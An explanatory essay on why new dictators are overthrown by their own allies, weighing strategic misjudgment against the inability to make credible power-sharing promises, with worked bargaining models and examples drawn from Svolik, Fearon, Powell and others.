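# Why New Dictators Fall: Bad Strategy or Promises No One Can Believe

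## What does it take for a new dictator to consolidate power?

A dictatorship is a government whose citizens do not choose their rulers through fair and reasonably competitive elections. Roughly 40 percent of the world's countries had one when Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), took stock. A person who comes to head such a government, whether by force, by inheritance or by rising through a party, seldom gets there alone, and the people who helped him up can usually bring him down. Consolidation is the process by which a new ruler becomes hard for his own allies to remove. (The pronoun is nearly always right: Geddes and her co-authors found one woman in their data, a regent in Swaziland.)

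Many new rulers never consolidate power. Their own allies overthrow them, sometimes within months. One explanation is that these rulers dismiss, reward or trust the wrong people. Another is that they cannot make a believable promise to share power, so their allies strike while they still can.

### The ruler and the people he depends on

No dictator alone controls enough soldiers, money and officials to govern a country. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik defines the ruling coalition as the people who support a dictator and, together with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. His opening example is Bashar al-Asad, who trained as an eye doctor, had no political career until his older brother died in a car accident, and became president of Syria in July 2000. Asad's father had spent his last years building him a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business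 elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party.

Who belongs to the coalition depends on the kind of regime. According to Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, the coalition in a party regime is usually the party's central committee or politburo. In a military regime, it is the junta, a group of senior officers who rule together, and often some other high-ranking officers. A personalist ruler, who controls appointments, policy and the security forces without effective limits from a party or the army, picks the coalition's members himself.

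Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues distinguish the selectorate, the people who could become a ruler's essential supporters, from the winning coalition, the smaller group whose support he currently needs. In their theory, a ruler is safest when the selectorate is large and the winning coalition is small, because he can then easily replace any supporter. Frantz and Ezrow find the idea useful but hard to test, since in most dictatorships nobody can tell who is in the selectorate.

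A coup d'état is, roughly, the forcible removal of a ruler by people inside his own regime. Scholars define coups differently, and this changes the statistics. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, require a faction of the political elite to seize executive office by force and substantially change both the leadership and its policies. They exclude revolutions, popular uprisings and rebel victories in civil wars. Geddes and colleagues count only removals by members of the military, while Svolik counts forced removal by any regime insider, military or civilian. The Soviet party leaders who replaced Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964 carried out a coup by Svolik's definition, but not by that of Geddes and colleagues.

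A coup does not always end the regime. If one general from the command council replaces another and the same group keeps choosing leaders, Geddes and colleagues record a change of leader within a continuing regime. Consolidation depends on whether the dictator himself stays in power, so these cases count as failures of consolidation even if the junta continues to rule.

A purge, by contrast, is the forced removal of members of the ruling coalition from their posts. A recent example comes from Niger, where General Abdourahamane Tchiani took power in July 2023 and General Moussa Salaou Barmou, a fellow member of the junta, became his top military commander. In late August 2026, soldiers mutinied in the capital for almost a day. Two weeks later, Tchiani replaced Barmou without giving a reason, according to ABC News' *Niger's junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026).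 Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026) then relayed an unconfirmed report that Barmou was under house arrest. Outsiders cannot tell from these facts whether Tchiani had discovered a disloyal colleague, wrongly suspected a loyal one, or used the mutiny as an opportunity to weaken a potential rival.

### Why nobody can enforce a bargain at the top

A dictator's allies can't take him to court over a broken agreement, as business partners could, because he can remove any judge who might rule against him. According to Svolik, two features set authoritarian politics apart: no independent authority has the power to enforce agreements between the ruler, his allies and the forces that carry out repression, and violence is always available and settles conflicts in the last resort. In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) specifically name independent high courts as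 the institution that democracies have and dictatorships lack.

Public promises are hard to enforce. When soldiers took over Guinea-Bissau, they promised a transition to civilian rule within a year. In November 2026 they postponed elections until November 2028 (ABC News, *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028*, 2026). Unarmed civilians could not hold them to the original date. Allies in a ruling coalition are better placed because some of them command troops. But they can punish a ruler who cheats them only by threatening to remove him, as Svolik argues in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), and that threat is dangerous for everyone.

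Armed men with no court above them can share power when the weaker ones fear being eliminated next. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which Gehlbach and colleagues review, each member of a group has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup stronger than the rest can eliminate the rest and divide the spoils in proportion to power, but its members cannot bind themselves to spare one another afterwards. Two members of unequal strength can never share power, since the stronger eliminates the weaker. But a group of three with powers 3, 4 and 5 is stable. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because the stronger would then eliminate him.

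If a fourth member with power 10 joins the members with powers 3, 4 and 5, he is stronger than any two of them combined, so no pair could safely share a coalition with him. But the three together have power 12, so they eliminate him. A member's strength can therefore be a reason for the others to overthrow him. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the fate of Lavrentii Beria, the security chief whom other Soviet leaders removed after Stalin's death. This very simple model assumes that everyone knows everyone's power and that the stronger side always wins, but it does show that both peace and bloodshed among leaders can occur without anyone acting foolishly.

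### How dictators lose office

Svolik collected every case between 1946 and 2008 in which an authoritarian leader lost power by nonconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He found 316 such leaders and could establish how 303 of them lost power.

| Manner of exit | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders (a coup in Svolik's wide sense) | 205 | 68% |
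| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The 68 percent is a share of irregular exits only. Gehlbach and colleagues, summarising Svolik's data on all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same years, report that about two-thirds broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence. These categories overlap, so a bloody military coup falls under all three. If "irregular" means nearly the same thing in both counts, insiders account for about 45 percent of all leadership changes.

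The pattern has also shifted since the height of the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and looked at military coups on their own. Coups accounted for about half of autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10 percent in the last decade of the data. Revolts rose from 4 percent of exits to 12 percent after the Cold War, and to one in four between 2010 and 2012. Those three years include the Arab uprisings, so they are a poor guide to the long run. Still, the 68 percent figure covers six decades and should not be read as a current rate.

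These figures also don't separate new rulers from established ones. Coups remain the most common kind of exit even when Svolik excludes dictators who lasted less than a year. He excluded them because short-lived leaders might be especially vulnerable, through either inexperience or a weaker hold on power. These two possibilities resemble the two rival explanations, but a count of exits can't be used to tell them apart because it records who removed the ruler and not why.

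### Misjudgment or distrust

A dictator misjudges when wrong beliefs or wrong reasoning lead him to choose a course with worse prospects than another feasible one. A new dictator can easily do so, because within days he must decide who gets which ministry, who keeps command of which troops and whose warnings to believe, and a military career has taught him little of this. Many groups that seize power have hardly thought about what to do afterward. Geddes and colleagues cite historians who found this in the coups in Sudan in 1958, Iraq in 1968 and Mauritania in 2008. The Mauritanian plotters took power efficiently but had not properly thought through who would sit on the new ruling council. If misjudgment is the main reason new dictators fall, a way to survive usually exists, and the rulers who fall are mostly the ones who missed it.

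Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, makes a strong case that strategy matters: "dictators play chess, not blackjack". She objects that the leading theories attribute a strongman's rise to elites' failure to stop him and give little weight to his own choices. Using data on 386 authoritarian leaders from 1946 to 2004, she finds that they gather power piece by piece, and that their earlier moves shape their later ones in ways that outside circumstances alone can't explain. This is good evidence that consolidation has a strategic order, but it doesn't show that the rulers who failed had a better option. Rulers' errors can have major consequences, and Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) attributes many transitions to freer government to them.

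In a hypothetical case, a colonel seizes power with the commanders of the air force, the armoured brigade and the police, and all three are content with their share. A jealous aide falsely tells him that the air force commander is plotting, and the colonel dismisses the commander. The other two, who had not considered rebelling, conclude that loyalty will not protect them, and they arrest the colonel within a week. He would still be in office if he had doubted the aide.

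The commitment explanation does not assume a strategic error. A commitment failure is a conflict that arises because one side would gain by breaking its promise later, and everyone knows it. It differs from an information failure, in which conflict arises because one side cannot learn the other's strength or intentions. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) argues that dictators who cannot commit to not abusing their loyal friends will be in permanent danger of being overthrown, by the ruling elite as well as by outside rivals. The danger is greatest early on, when allies still have the means to act but can see that they are losing them.

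In another invented case, a general and two commanders have taken power together, and control of the country is worth 90 units. The general offers each commander 30 and keeps 30. But within a year his new presidential guard will be strong enough for him to keep 80 and leave them 5 each. If the commanders rebel now, the fighting destroys a third of the prize, and they have a 60 percent chance of winning the remaining 60 and splitting it. Losers get nothing. Rebellion is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each commander, which is better than 5, and 0.4 × 60 = 24 to the general. All three would prefer the even split, and the general may sincerely mean his offer. The commanders rebel anyway, even though no one has misjudged the situation.

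Much of the theory behind this explanation assumes that rulers are rational. Gehlbach and colleagues say the key assumption in the models they review is that autocrats pursue their aims as rationally as democratic politicians do. Such models can prove that a ruler can be overthrown without blundering, but not that blunders are rare, because they exclude blunders from the start.

### Which obstacle binds

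A ruler may well be both poorly advised and distrusted. The binding constraint is the problem whose removal would most improve his chance of survival. Suppose a ruler has a 30 percent chance of lasting three years. Flawless judgment alone would raise it to 35 percent, while believable promises alone would raise it to 70 percent, so distrust is the binding constraint. If the two figures were swapped, poor judgment would be the binding constraint, even though his allies distrusted him just as much. Even a long list of a fallen dictator's mistakes therefore does not establish that they brought him down.

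The obstacles may also interact. If removing either one alone raised the ruler's chance from 30 percent to only 33, but removing both raised it to 80, naming one of them as the cause would be misleading. Sometimes the main obstacle is something else. The soldiers who mutinied in Niger in 2026 were mostly young men from outside the junta. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, argues in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that a losing war against jihadist insurgents, whose burden falls on the lower ranks, breeds discontent inside the army that keeps the junta in power. Shrewder appointments or a firmer bargain among the generals would not end that war.

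One way to tell the two explanations apart, at least in theory, is to ask what would happen if a new dictator had a perfect adviser. This adviser would always identify the available option with the best prospects, but could not create new options or change what the ruler will want next year. If new dictators fall because they misjudge their options, the adviser would prevent most early overthrows. The colonel, for example, would keep his air force commander and stay in power. If they fall because their commanders distrust them, the adviser would find no offer that the general's commanders would believe, and they would still rebel. If the commanders knew how well advised the general was, they might rebel even sooner, because they would expect him to outmanoeuvre them more thoroughly later and so would have less to gain by waiting.

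The adviser might tell the general to disband his guard. That helps only if the commanders can see that he has done it and will not quietly rebuild it, and if he is safe from them without it. Some arrangements make promises easier to believe. Magaloni points to ruling parties and elections, and Svolik to councils that meet under fixed rules, where allies can notice early that the ruler is taking more than his share. If a ruler could have set up such an arrangement but overlooked it, his fall counts as misjudgment, even though his allies acted out of distrust. How much advice could help therefore depends heavily on how often new rulers can set up such arrangements.

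## Why would a ruler and his allies fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Even the winners of a coup lose something, because soldiers die, trade stops, and the government they take over is poorer than the one they fought for. If both sides can foresee roughly how a fight would go, they could divide the government's income accordingly and avoid these losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states don't always reach such deals. His answers also apply to rulers and their allies because, like states, they have no court above them to enforce a bargain.

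### Why some deal should beat fighting

In Fearon's simplest example, two players can divide $100 if they agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose side A would win a fight against side B with probability p, and fighting would cost them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this bargaining range is the total cost of fighting, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal.

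Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. Both assumptions seem doubtful in a new dictatorship. Men who have just staged a coup probably tolerate risk better than most people, and only one of them can be president. Fearon argues, however, that side payments or lotteries can divide almost anything. Mafia bosses, for example, apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

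In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that even if the prize cannot be divided and both sides love risk, a lottery with the same odds as the fight is better than fighting because it destroys nothing. But the loser of the lottery still has his army. If two colonels tossed a coin for the presidency, the one who lost could send his tanks to the palace the next morning. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as a commitment failure, which leaves information failures and commitment failures as the two main reasons why rational opponents fight.

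### When the ruler cannot tell how strong his general is

Suppose a government has an income of 100 a year, and the ruler must decide how much of this year's income to give his most powerful general. A coup would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winner and nothing for the loser. A strong general would win with probability 0.5, so a coup is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to him and he will accept no less. A weak general would win with probability 0.2 and will settle for 0.2 × 80 = 16. A ruler who knew which general he faced would offer him 40 or 16 accordingly, and there would be no coup.

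A ruler who doesn't know has only two sensible offers, because anything between 16 and 40 overpays a weak general without satisfying a strong one. An offer of 40 guarantees peace and leaves the ruler 60. An offer of 16 leaves him 84 if the general is weak. If the general is strong, he rebels, and the ruler can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40. With q as the probability that the general is strong, the low offer is worth

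84(1 − q) + 40q = 84 − 44q,

which is more than 60 whenever q is below 24/44, or about 0.55. If q is 0.3, the low offer is worth 70.8, and the ruler does better to make it even though he knows it carries a 30 percent risk of a coup attempt.

This calculation treats losing power as a loss of income only. If the ruler also expects to be killed, and counts that as a further loss of 100, the low offer is better for him only when q is below about 0.26. Fear for his life should make him more generous, but it doesn't remove the temptation to gamble.

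Asking the general how strong he is wouldn't help the ruler. A weak general would gain 24 by passing for a strong one, so weak and strong generals alike would claim to be strong. Fearon proves a version of this for states. In his model, a statement changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war if the speaker loses nothing by making it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected some bluster from St. Petersburg and gave the warning little weight.

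A signal is more convincing if it would be too risky for a weak general to send, but Fearon shows that such signals can increase the risk of war as well as reduce it. Moving a brigade close to the capital, for instance, might show a general's strength, but it also looks like the start of a coup.

Sometimes the stronger side would rather keep its strength secret. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance if it struck immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses, but explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely. A general who is considering a coup has the same reason to stay quiet, and feigning loyalty makes him even harder to read.

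Allies can also lack information, since a ruler can hide how much money there is to share. In *A Model of Spoils Politics*, Dal Bó and Powell (2009) analyse a government that knows the size of the spoils and an opposing faction that does not. The government offers the faction a share, and the faction accepts or fights. Fighting becomes more likely as the spoils shrink, which matches the strong evidence that civil war is more common where incomes are low. The faction in their model is an opposition group, but generals who never see the accounts face the same problem.

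A simplified example shows why a poor ruler is in more danger. Suppose income is either 100 or 50, and only the ruler knows which. The general has an even chance of winning a coup, and a coup destroys a fifth of the income. The general should therefore accept 40 from a rich ruler and 20 from a poor one. But if he always accepted 20, every rich ruler would claim to be poor. He can prevent this by rebelling half the time when he is offered 20. A rich ruler who lied would then keep 80 half the time and expect only 40 the other half, an average of 60, which is what he keeps by paying 40. A poor ruler therefore faces a coup half the time, even though he offers as much as the general could expect to get from one.

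### When everyone knows everything

A commitment failure can happen even when neither side hides anything from the other. Suppose the general is strong and everyone knows it. The government will earn 100 a year for ten more years, and a coup would destroy a fifth of all income from then on. A coup now would give the general and the ruler an even chance of winning the remaining 800, so fighting is worth 400 to each. If the ruler instead paid the general 45 a year, the general would receive 450 and the ruler would keep 550, leaving both better off than if they fought.

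But the ruler is building up a guard that will cut the general's chance of winning to 0.1 from next year. A coup will then be worth only 0.1 × 720 = 72 to the general over the remaining nine years, and the ruler will be able to keep him quiet with 8 a year. The general knows this, so he doesn't believe the promise of 45. Even if the ruler hands over all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 100 + 72 = 172, far less than the 400 from striking now. The general will wait only if 100 + 720p ≥ 400, where p is his later chance of winning, so p must be at least about 0.42.

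These figures use Fearon's assumption that the ruler can later make take-it-or-leave-it offers. A general who bargains well might get more. Powell assumes only that the ruler will never accept less than he could expect to win by fighting. Next year that will be 0.9 × 720 = 648, which leaves at most 252 of the remaining 900 for the general. Waiting could then be worth as much as 352 to him, which is still too little to stop him from striking. A chance of winning next year of about 0.17, instead of 0.1, would be enough to keep the peace.

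Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down if the amount the rising side could secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than fighting would destroy. In this example, the ruler could secure 400 by force now and 648 next year, a rise of 248, while a coup would destroy only 200. Powell finds the same mechanism in several different-looking models, including Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups and Fearon's model of long civil wars.

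The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the general's chance of winning instead falls by four percentage points a year, from 0.50 now to 0.14 in the tenth year. The ruler can keep him loyal by paying about 69 this year, 62 next year and so on down to 11 in the tenth. Each payment makes up for what the general loses by waiting another year, and they total 400, as much as he could expect from a coup now. Nobody has to trust a long-term promise, because every year the ruler would rather pay than face a coup.

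Like the declining states Fearon describes, the general in the original example fears the peace he will have to accept once his rival is stronger, even if he doesn't fear arrest.

Surprise can destroy a deal even if neither side is growing stronger. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the general wins with probability 0.65 if he strikes first and 0.35 if the ruler does. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 80 = 52 to each of them, and no division of 100 can give them both 52. Powell points out that holding back works like a sudden loss of power, because it gives the other side the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this alone explains many wars, since even the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons. Surprise is probably more important within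 a regime, where coups and purges depend heavily on it.

Peace can also be too expensive to maintain. In another of Powell's models, each side must keep spending on arms to deter the other. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the income, and a patient ruler and general together spend more than that guarding against each other, at least one of them would do better to fight once and stop paying. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

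### Bad luck and bad reasoning

The ruler who offers 16 to a general who turns out to be strong may just have been unlucky. If he had good grounds for putting the chance of a strong general at 0.3, the low offer was the better bet. Suppose instead that his officers' reports supported a figure of 0.7, but he dismissed them because the general had always been polite to him. The low offer was then worth only 53.2, against a certain 60 from the high one, and his fall counts as misjudgment.

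The same question arises when two sides disagree about who would win. If both players in Fearon's $100 example feel sure of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that most wars begin with such a disagreement, and he blamed it largely on moods and wishful thinking. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they don't, either they have different information or at least one of them is reasoning imperfectly, which for Fearon includes being confused by a complicated situation.

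An error can also create a commitment failure. If the general overestimates how strong the new guard will be, he may rebel against a ruler he could have served safely. And if the ruler never needed the guard, his own misjudgment gives the general a reason to rebel.

In the first example, with q at 0.3, a reliable spy who could identify strong generals would raise the ruler's expected income from 70.8 to 76.8 and prevent every coup. In the commitment example, a spy would not help, because the ruler already knows that the general is strong and about to rebel.

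### What evidence could tell them apart

Real conflicts usually mix these causes. Gehlbach and colleagues identify unequal information and commitment problems as the two themes running through formal models of dictatorship, and Svolik's 2009 model of ruling coalitions combines them. They combine easily in the ten-year example if the general doesn't know how large the guard will be. A small guard would leave him a 0.45 chance of winning later, making waiting worth up to 100 + 324 = 424. A large one would cut that chance to 0.1, making waiting worth at most 172. Striking now is still worth 400, so he rebels if he thinks the chance of a large guard is above about one in ten. A ruler who plans a small guard may fall because he can't prove it. The general has reason to fear a large guard only because a ruler who had one would cheat him.

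Fearon sees a similar mixture of causes in the outbreak of the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, which made them more willing to risk war, but they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria have its way in Serbia.

The models nevertheless predict different evidence for each cause.

| Evidence | Information failure | Commitment failure | Error of reasoning |
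|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of who would win | May differ, because each side has its own information | Can be identical | May differ among people who saw the same reports |
| Effect of reliable news about the other side's strength | Makes a deal possible | Leaves the conflict in place | Little, if the ruler ignores it |
| Timing of the coup or purge | After an offer that proves too low | Before a shift in power that people can foresee | No set pattern |
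| What would have satisfied the allies | A larger payment | A payment they could be sure of keeping | An offer that the ruler could have recognised as better |

Powell stresses that if uncertainty causes a conflict, the conflict should end as the two sides learn more about each other. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters generally knew each other's strength and resolve well. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but it went to war as it became more certain of them. Coups are usually too short for this test. A break between officers who have served together for many years is a closer equivalent, although even they may not know each other's intentions.

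Fearon suggests looking at whether leaders revise their estimates of the other side's strength. If an ally refuses an offer that should have satisfied him, a rational ruler should suspect that the ally is stronger than he had thought. Fearon could not think of a clear case from any international crisis where leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of victory because the other side stood firm, though they often changed their minds about its willingness to fight. He concludes that faulty reasoning may explain disagreements about military strength better than secret information does. This supports the misjudgment explanation, and it comes from one of the main theorists of rational conflict.

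Officers who have overthrown a ruler have a strong reason to claim that he was about to purge them, because it makes the coup look like self-defence. Letters, orders and minutes from before the coup are better evidence than memoirs, particularly if they record what the plotters expected to happen if they waited. Even good documents may not show which explanation is right. Powell notes that once bargainers have private information, theorists can reconcile almost any behaviour with rational choice, so historians may have to judge which explanation best fits a group of cases.

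A single fall is also weak evidence because it depends partly on chance. *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Imagine 100 rulers who each make the low offer when the chance of a strong general is 0.3. About 30 will face a coup, and about 15 will lose power. A historian who studied only those 15 could conclude that these rulers had underpaid their generals through poor judgment, but the other 85 made the same choice for the same reasons.

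## Why can a new ruler not simply promise to share power?

A new ruler who fears his allies can try to protect himself by promising them a lasting share of the government's money and offices. No court can make him keep the promise, so it is credible only to the extent that his allies can hurt him for breaking it. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that an independent body strong enough to enforce the division would limit the powers that the ruler and his allies want to monopolise, so they can't solve the problem by creating one.

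### Why the strongest man may fall first

In 2008 Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published the model in which four men with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10 are reduced to three. As Gehlbach and colleagues explain it, a coalition breaks up if it contains a smaller stable group whose members all want to eliminate someone else and are strong enough to do it. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power.

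The four men, A, B, C and D, have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. No two of them can share power for long. C, for example, would get five-ninths of the spoils by sharing with B, but all of them by eliminating B. A sensible man therefore won't join a group that is about to shrink to himself and someone stronger.

With all four present, a group needs more than half of the total power of 22 to eliminate the rest. D can't do it alone, because the others have 12 between them. Seven groups can:

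| Group | Combined power | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 13 | D eliminates A |
| B and D | 14 | D eliminates B |
| C and D | 15 | D eliminates C |
| A, B and D | 17 | D outweighs A and B together (7) and eliminates both |
| A, C and D | 18 | D outweighs A and C together (8) and eliminates both |
| B, C and D | 19 | D outweighs B and C together (9) and eliminates both |
| A, B and C | 12 | Nothing, because the weaker member of any pair would be next |

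Only A, B and C can act together safely, and all three gain: A's share rises from 14 percent to 25, B's from 18 to 33 and C's from 23 to 42. D loses everything even though he made no mistake, because everyone he might have recruited knew what would follow if they joined him.

Even a binding promise to spare his partner would not save D. If he and C eliminated the other two, C would get 5/15 of the spoils, or 33 percent, which is less than the 42 percent he gets with A and B. To win C over, D would have to promise him a larger share than C's strength could secure. Giving up some strength might not help D either. If he cut his power from 10 to 6, the other three would still each get more without him. At 4.5 he would survive, because A and B would then get more by joining him against C.

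Adding a stronger man can protect D. Gehlbach and colleagues note that a group with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 is stable, and they suggest thinking of the fifth man as Stalin and of D as Beria. The first four have a combined power of 22 and could eliminate the fifth, but D refuses because A, B and C would then turn on him, and those three are too weak to act without him. Once the fifth man dies, D has no protection. The match with Beria's arrest in June 1953, less than four months after Stalin's death, is suggestive, although a theorist who can choose the numbers can fit many outcomes.

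The model supports the commitment explanation less fully than it may seem to. A, B and C remove D because they profit from it. Eliminating a man destroys none of the spoils, so D's fall is not a loss that all four wanted to avoid. The four men's inability to make believable promises explains which of them can safely combine, and why they stop at three.

### How a ruler takes power in small steps

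In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, each man's power is fixed. But in Svolik's 2009 model, the dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup. Svolik's later book calls such a coup an allies' rebellion, after the barons' right to rebel, which Magna Carta recognised in 1215.

If a rebellion were certain to succeed and put no one in danger, the allies would rebel against every power grab, and the ruler would not try one. But a coup can fail, and the men who attempt it may be shot. Keeping one regiment or ministry may not be worth that risk. Svolik argues that even a little uncertainty about a rebellion's success weakens the allies' threat, and the ruler can take advantage of this to grab more power.

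The allies may also be unsure whether the ruler has taken anything. Suppose he transfers a colonel who is close to them to a distant garrison. If the transfer is routine, the allies' position is still worth 60 to them. If it is the first step in a takeover of the army and they let it pass, their position is worth only 40. A coup now is worth 56 in either case. With r as the probability that the transfer is a power grab, waiting is worth

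60(1 − r) + 40r = 60 − 20r,

which is less than 56 whenever r is above 0.2. A scheming ruler can therefore go ahead as long as his allies think the chance of a plot is below one in five. An innocent ruler whose allies put the chance at 0.3 faces a coup over a routine transfer. He can't clear himself by giving his word, because a scheming ruler would give it too. As with the guard whose size the general could not know, the allies' uncertainty is dangerous only because the ruler can't bind himself.

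Each successful power grab also makes the next one safer for the ruler, since his allies have fewer troops and offices to resist with. Suppose a ruler needs six successful grabs before his allies can no longer threaten him, and each time there is a one in four chance that they overthrow him. His chance of completing all six is 0.75⁶, or about 18 percent. The risk would probably fall with each grab, but the example shows why Svolik expects the rise from first among equals to unchallenged autocrat to be rare but to occur in every kind of dictatorship.

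Svolik concludes that relations between a dictator and his allies take one of two forms. In a contested dictatorship, the allies can still use the threat of a coup to restrain the ruler, though imperfectly. In an established dictatorship, the ruler has gained so much power that this threat is no longer credible. His promises are no more believable than a new ruler's, but he no longer needs his allies to believe them. Machiavelli drew a similar contrast between the king of France, who could not take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, and the Turkish sultan, whose ministers were his slaves. Historians draw the same distinction between Stalin before and after the purges of the 1930s, and between Mao before 1958, when he still listened to interests within the system, and the later Mao, who overrode them.

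### Why sharing money is not sharing power

A ruler who is still contested might try to buy his allies' loyalty. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023) counts a deal as power sharing only if it divides the spoils and also shifts power, so that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. A deal that only divides the spoils is a transfer. In Saudi Arabia and other oil-rich Gulf states, citizens get well-paid government jobs and in return stay out of organised politics, but the jobs give them no hold over the ruler. Meng and colleagues put the deals in Bueno de Mesquita's selectorate theory in the same category. A supporter whom the ruler needs and pays this year gains no way to stop the ruler from replacing him next year.

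The weak general in the earlier example, with a 0.2 chance of winning, could expect 16 from a coup. If the ruler promises him 40 a year, he should still expect to be paid only 16, because that is enough to deter him from a coup. If the ruler makes him minister of defence, with authority over promotions and troop movements, his chance of winning might rise to 0.5, which would make a coup worth 40 to him. The general can then believe the promise, because the ruler can't safely pay him less.

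In principle, written rules could make a ruler's promises believable without guns. A parliament that controls the budget makes it harder for a ruler to take money back. But Meng and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which a ruler can easily override weak institutions, so his promise to respect them is no more believable than his promise to pay. In 2019 Sudan's military promised elections within 39 months, and in 2022 it was still in power. New dictators often face this problem because they have just shown how easily the old rules can be broken. Allies who want security then need the means to use force.

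Those means are dangerous to the ruler, because a minister who can defend his share of the spoils can also attempt a coup, even if the ruler has kept every promise. Meng and colleagues call this the threat-enhancing effect. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among three warring parties and provided for a merged army. Before the merger, the defence minister, Hissène Habré, turned his own troops on the government, and he had won by 1982.

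Paine also cites evidence that in Africa members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government attempt coups more often than members of excluded groups, and succeed more often. This fits the threat-enhancing effect but doesn't prove that the posts cause the coups, because rulers may give posts to the groups they already have most reason to fear. Excluding a group is also risky, since its members may start a civil war instead. Many rulers evidently think the risk of a coup is worth taking or can't avoid it, since in most dictatorships since 1945 someone other than the ruler has headed the defence ministry.

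### When a ruler will share power

Meng and colleagues set out three conditions under which a calculating ruler shares power. One is that his allies can punish him if he refuses. Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, took office without broad support, and rivals could have deposed him, so he had to share power. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire led a mass independence movement and had much less need to.

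The allies must also be willing to leave the ruler in power once they have their share. This depends on whether the deal reassures them more than it tempts them to seize power, and scholars of postcolonial Africa disagree about which effect is stronger. Philip Roessler believes rulers' promises stay so weak that bringing rivals into government breeds conflict. Anne Meng argued in her earlier work that the right concessions secure rivals' future share well enough to keep the peace. Paine has suggested that both can be right in different places. In his account, power sharing usually failed in countries with large precolonial states, where earlier wars and slave raiding had left little trust, and usually worked elsewhere.

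Finally, the ruler must prefer the deal to the risk of a fight. Many theories take this for granted because they assume that dictators value survival above everything else. But suppose a ruler cares only about his total income. If he keeps 90 a year for eight years before a revolt removes him, his total is 720. If he shares power and keeps 40 a year for fifteen years, his total is only 600. A biographer would probably call his refusal to share a fatal blunder, even though he foresaw the revolt and chose the larger income. Other members of the regime can also block a deal that the ruler wants. Generals, for instance, often resist admitting former rebels who killed their comrades.

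### When the allies cannot promise either

The threat-enhancing effect can reverse the commitment problem. In Paine's model, a ruler bargains with an opposition that can revolt only occasionally. He can make temporary payments or share power. Sharing power guarantees the opposition a permanent minimum income but also improves its chance of winning a later revolt.

In a ten-year example, the government earns 100 a year, and a coup would destroy a fifth of all income, leaving 800. A general's brigade is in the capital this year but will return to the border next year. A coup now would succeed with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 800 = 240 to the general and 560 to the ruler. Even this year's entire income of 100 is less than the coup is worth to the general, and he doesn't expect the ruler to keep paying once the brigade has gone.

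Making the general minister of defence would protect his income in later years. But if the post raises his chance of a successful coup to 0.6, he can demand 0.6 × 800 = 480, which leaves the ruler 520. The ruler would rather face a coup now, when he can expect 560. Both men would prefer to avoid the coup with a deal that gave the general the ministry and 300 over the ten years, and left the ruler 700. But the general can't credibly promise to take only 300, because once he is minister he can demand 480.

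A less powerful post might work. The general would accept it if it gave him a lasting chance of at least 0.3, and the ruler would offer it if that chance was no higher than 0.55. Whether an army has such a post is partly luck, but a ruler who has one to give and overlooks it has made a mistake.

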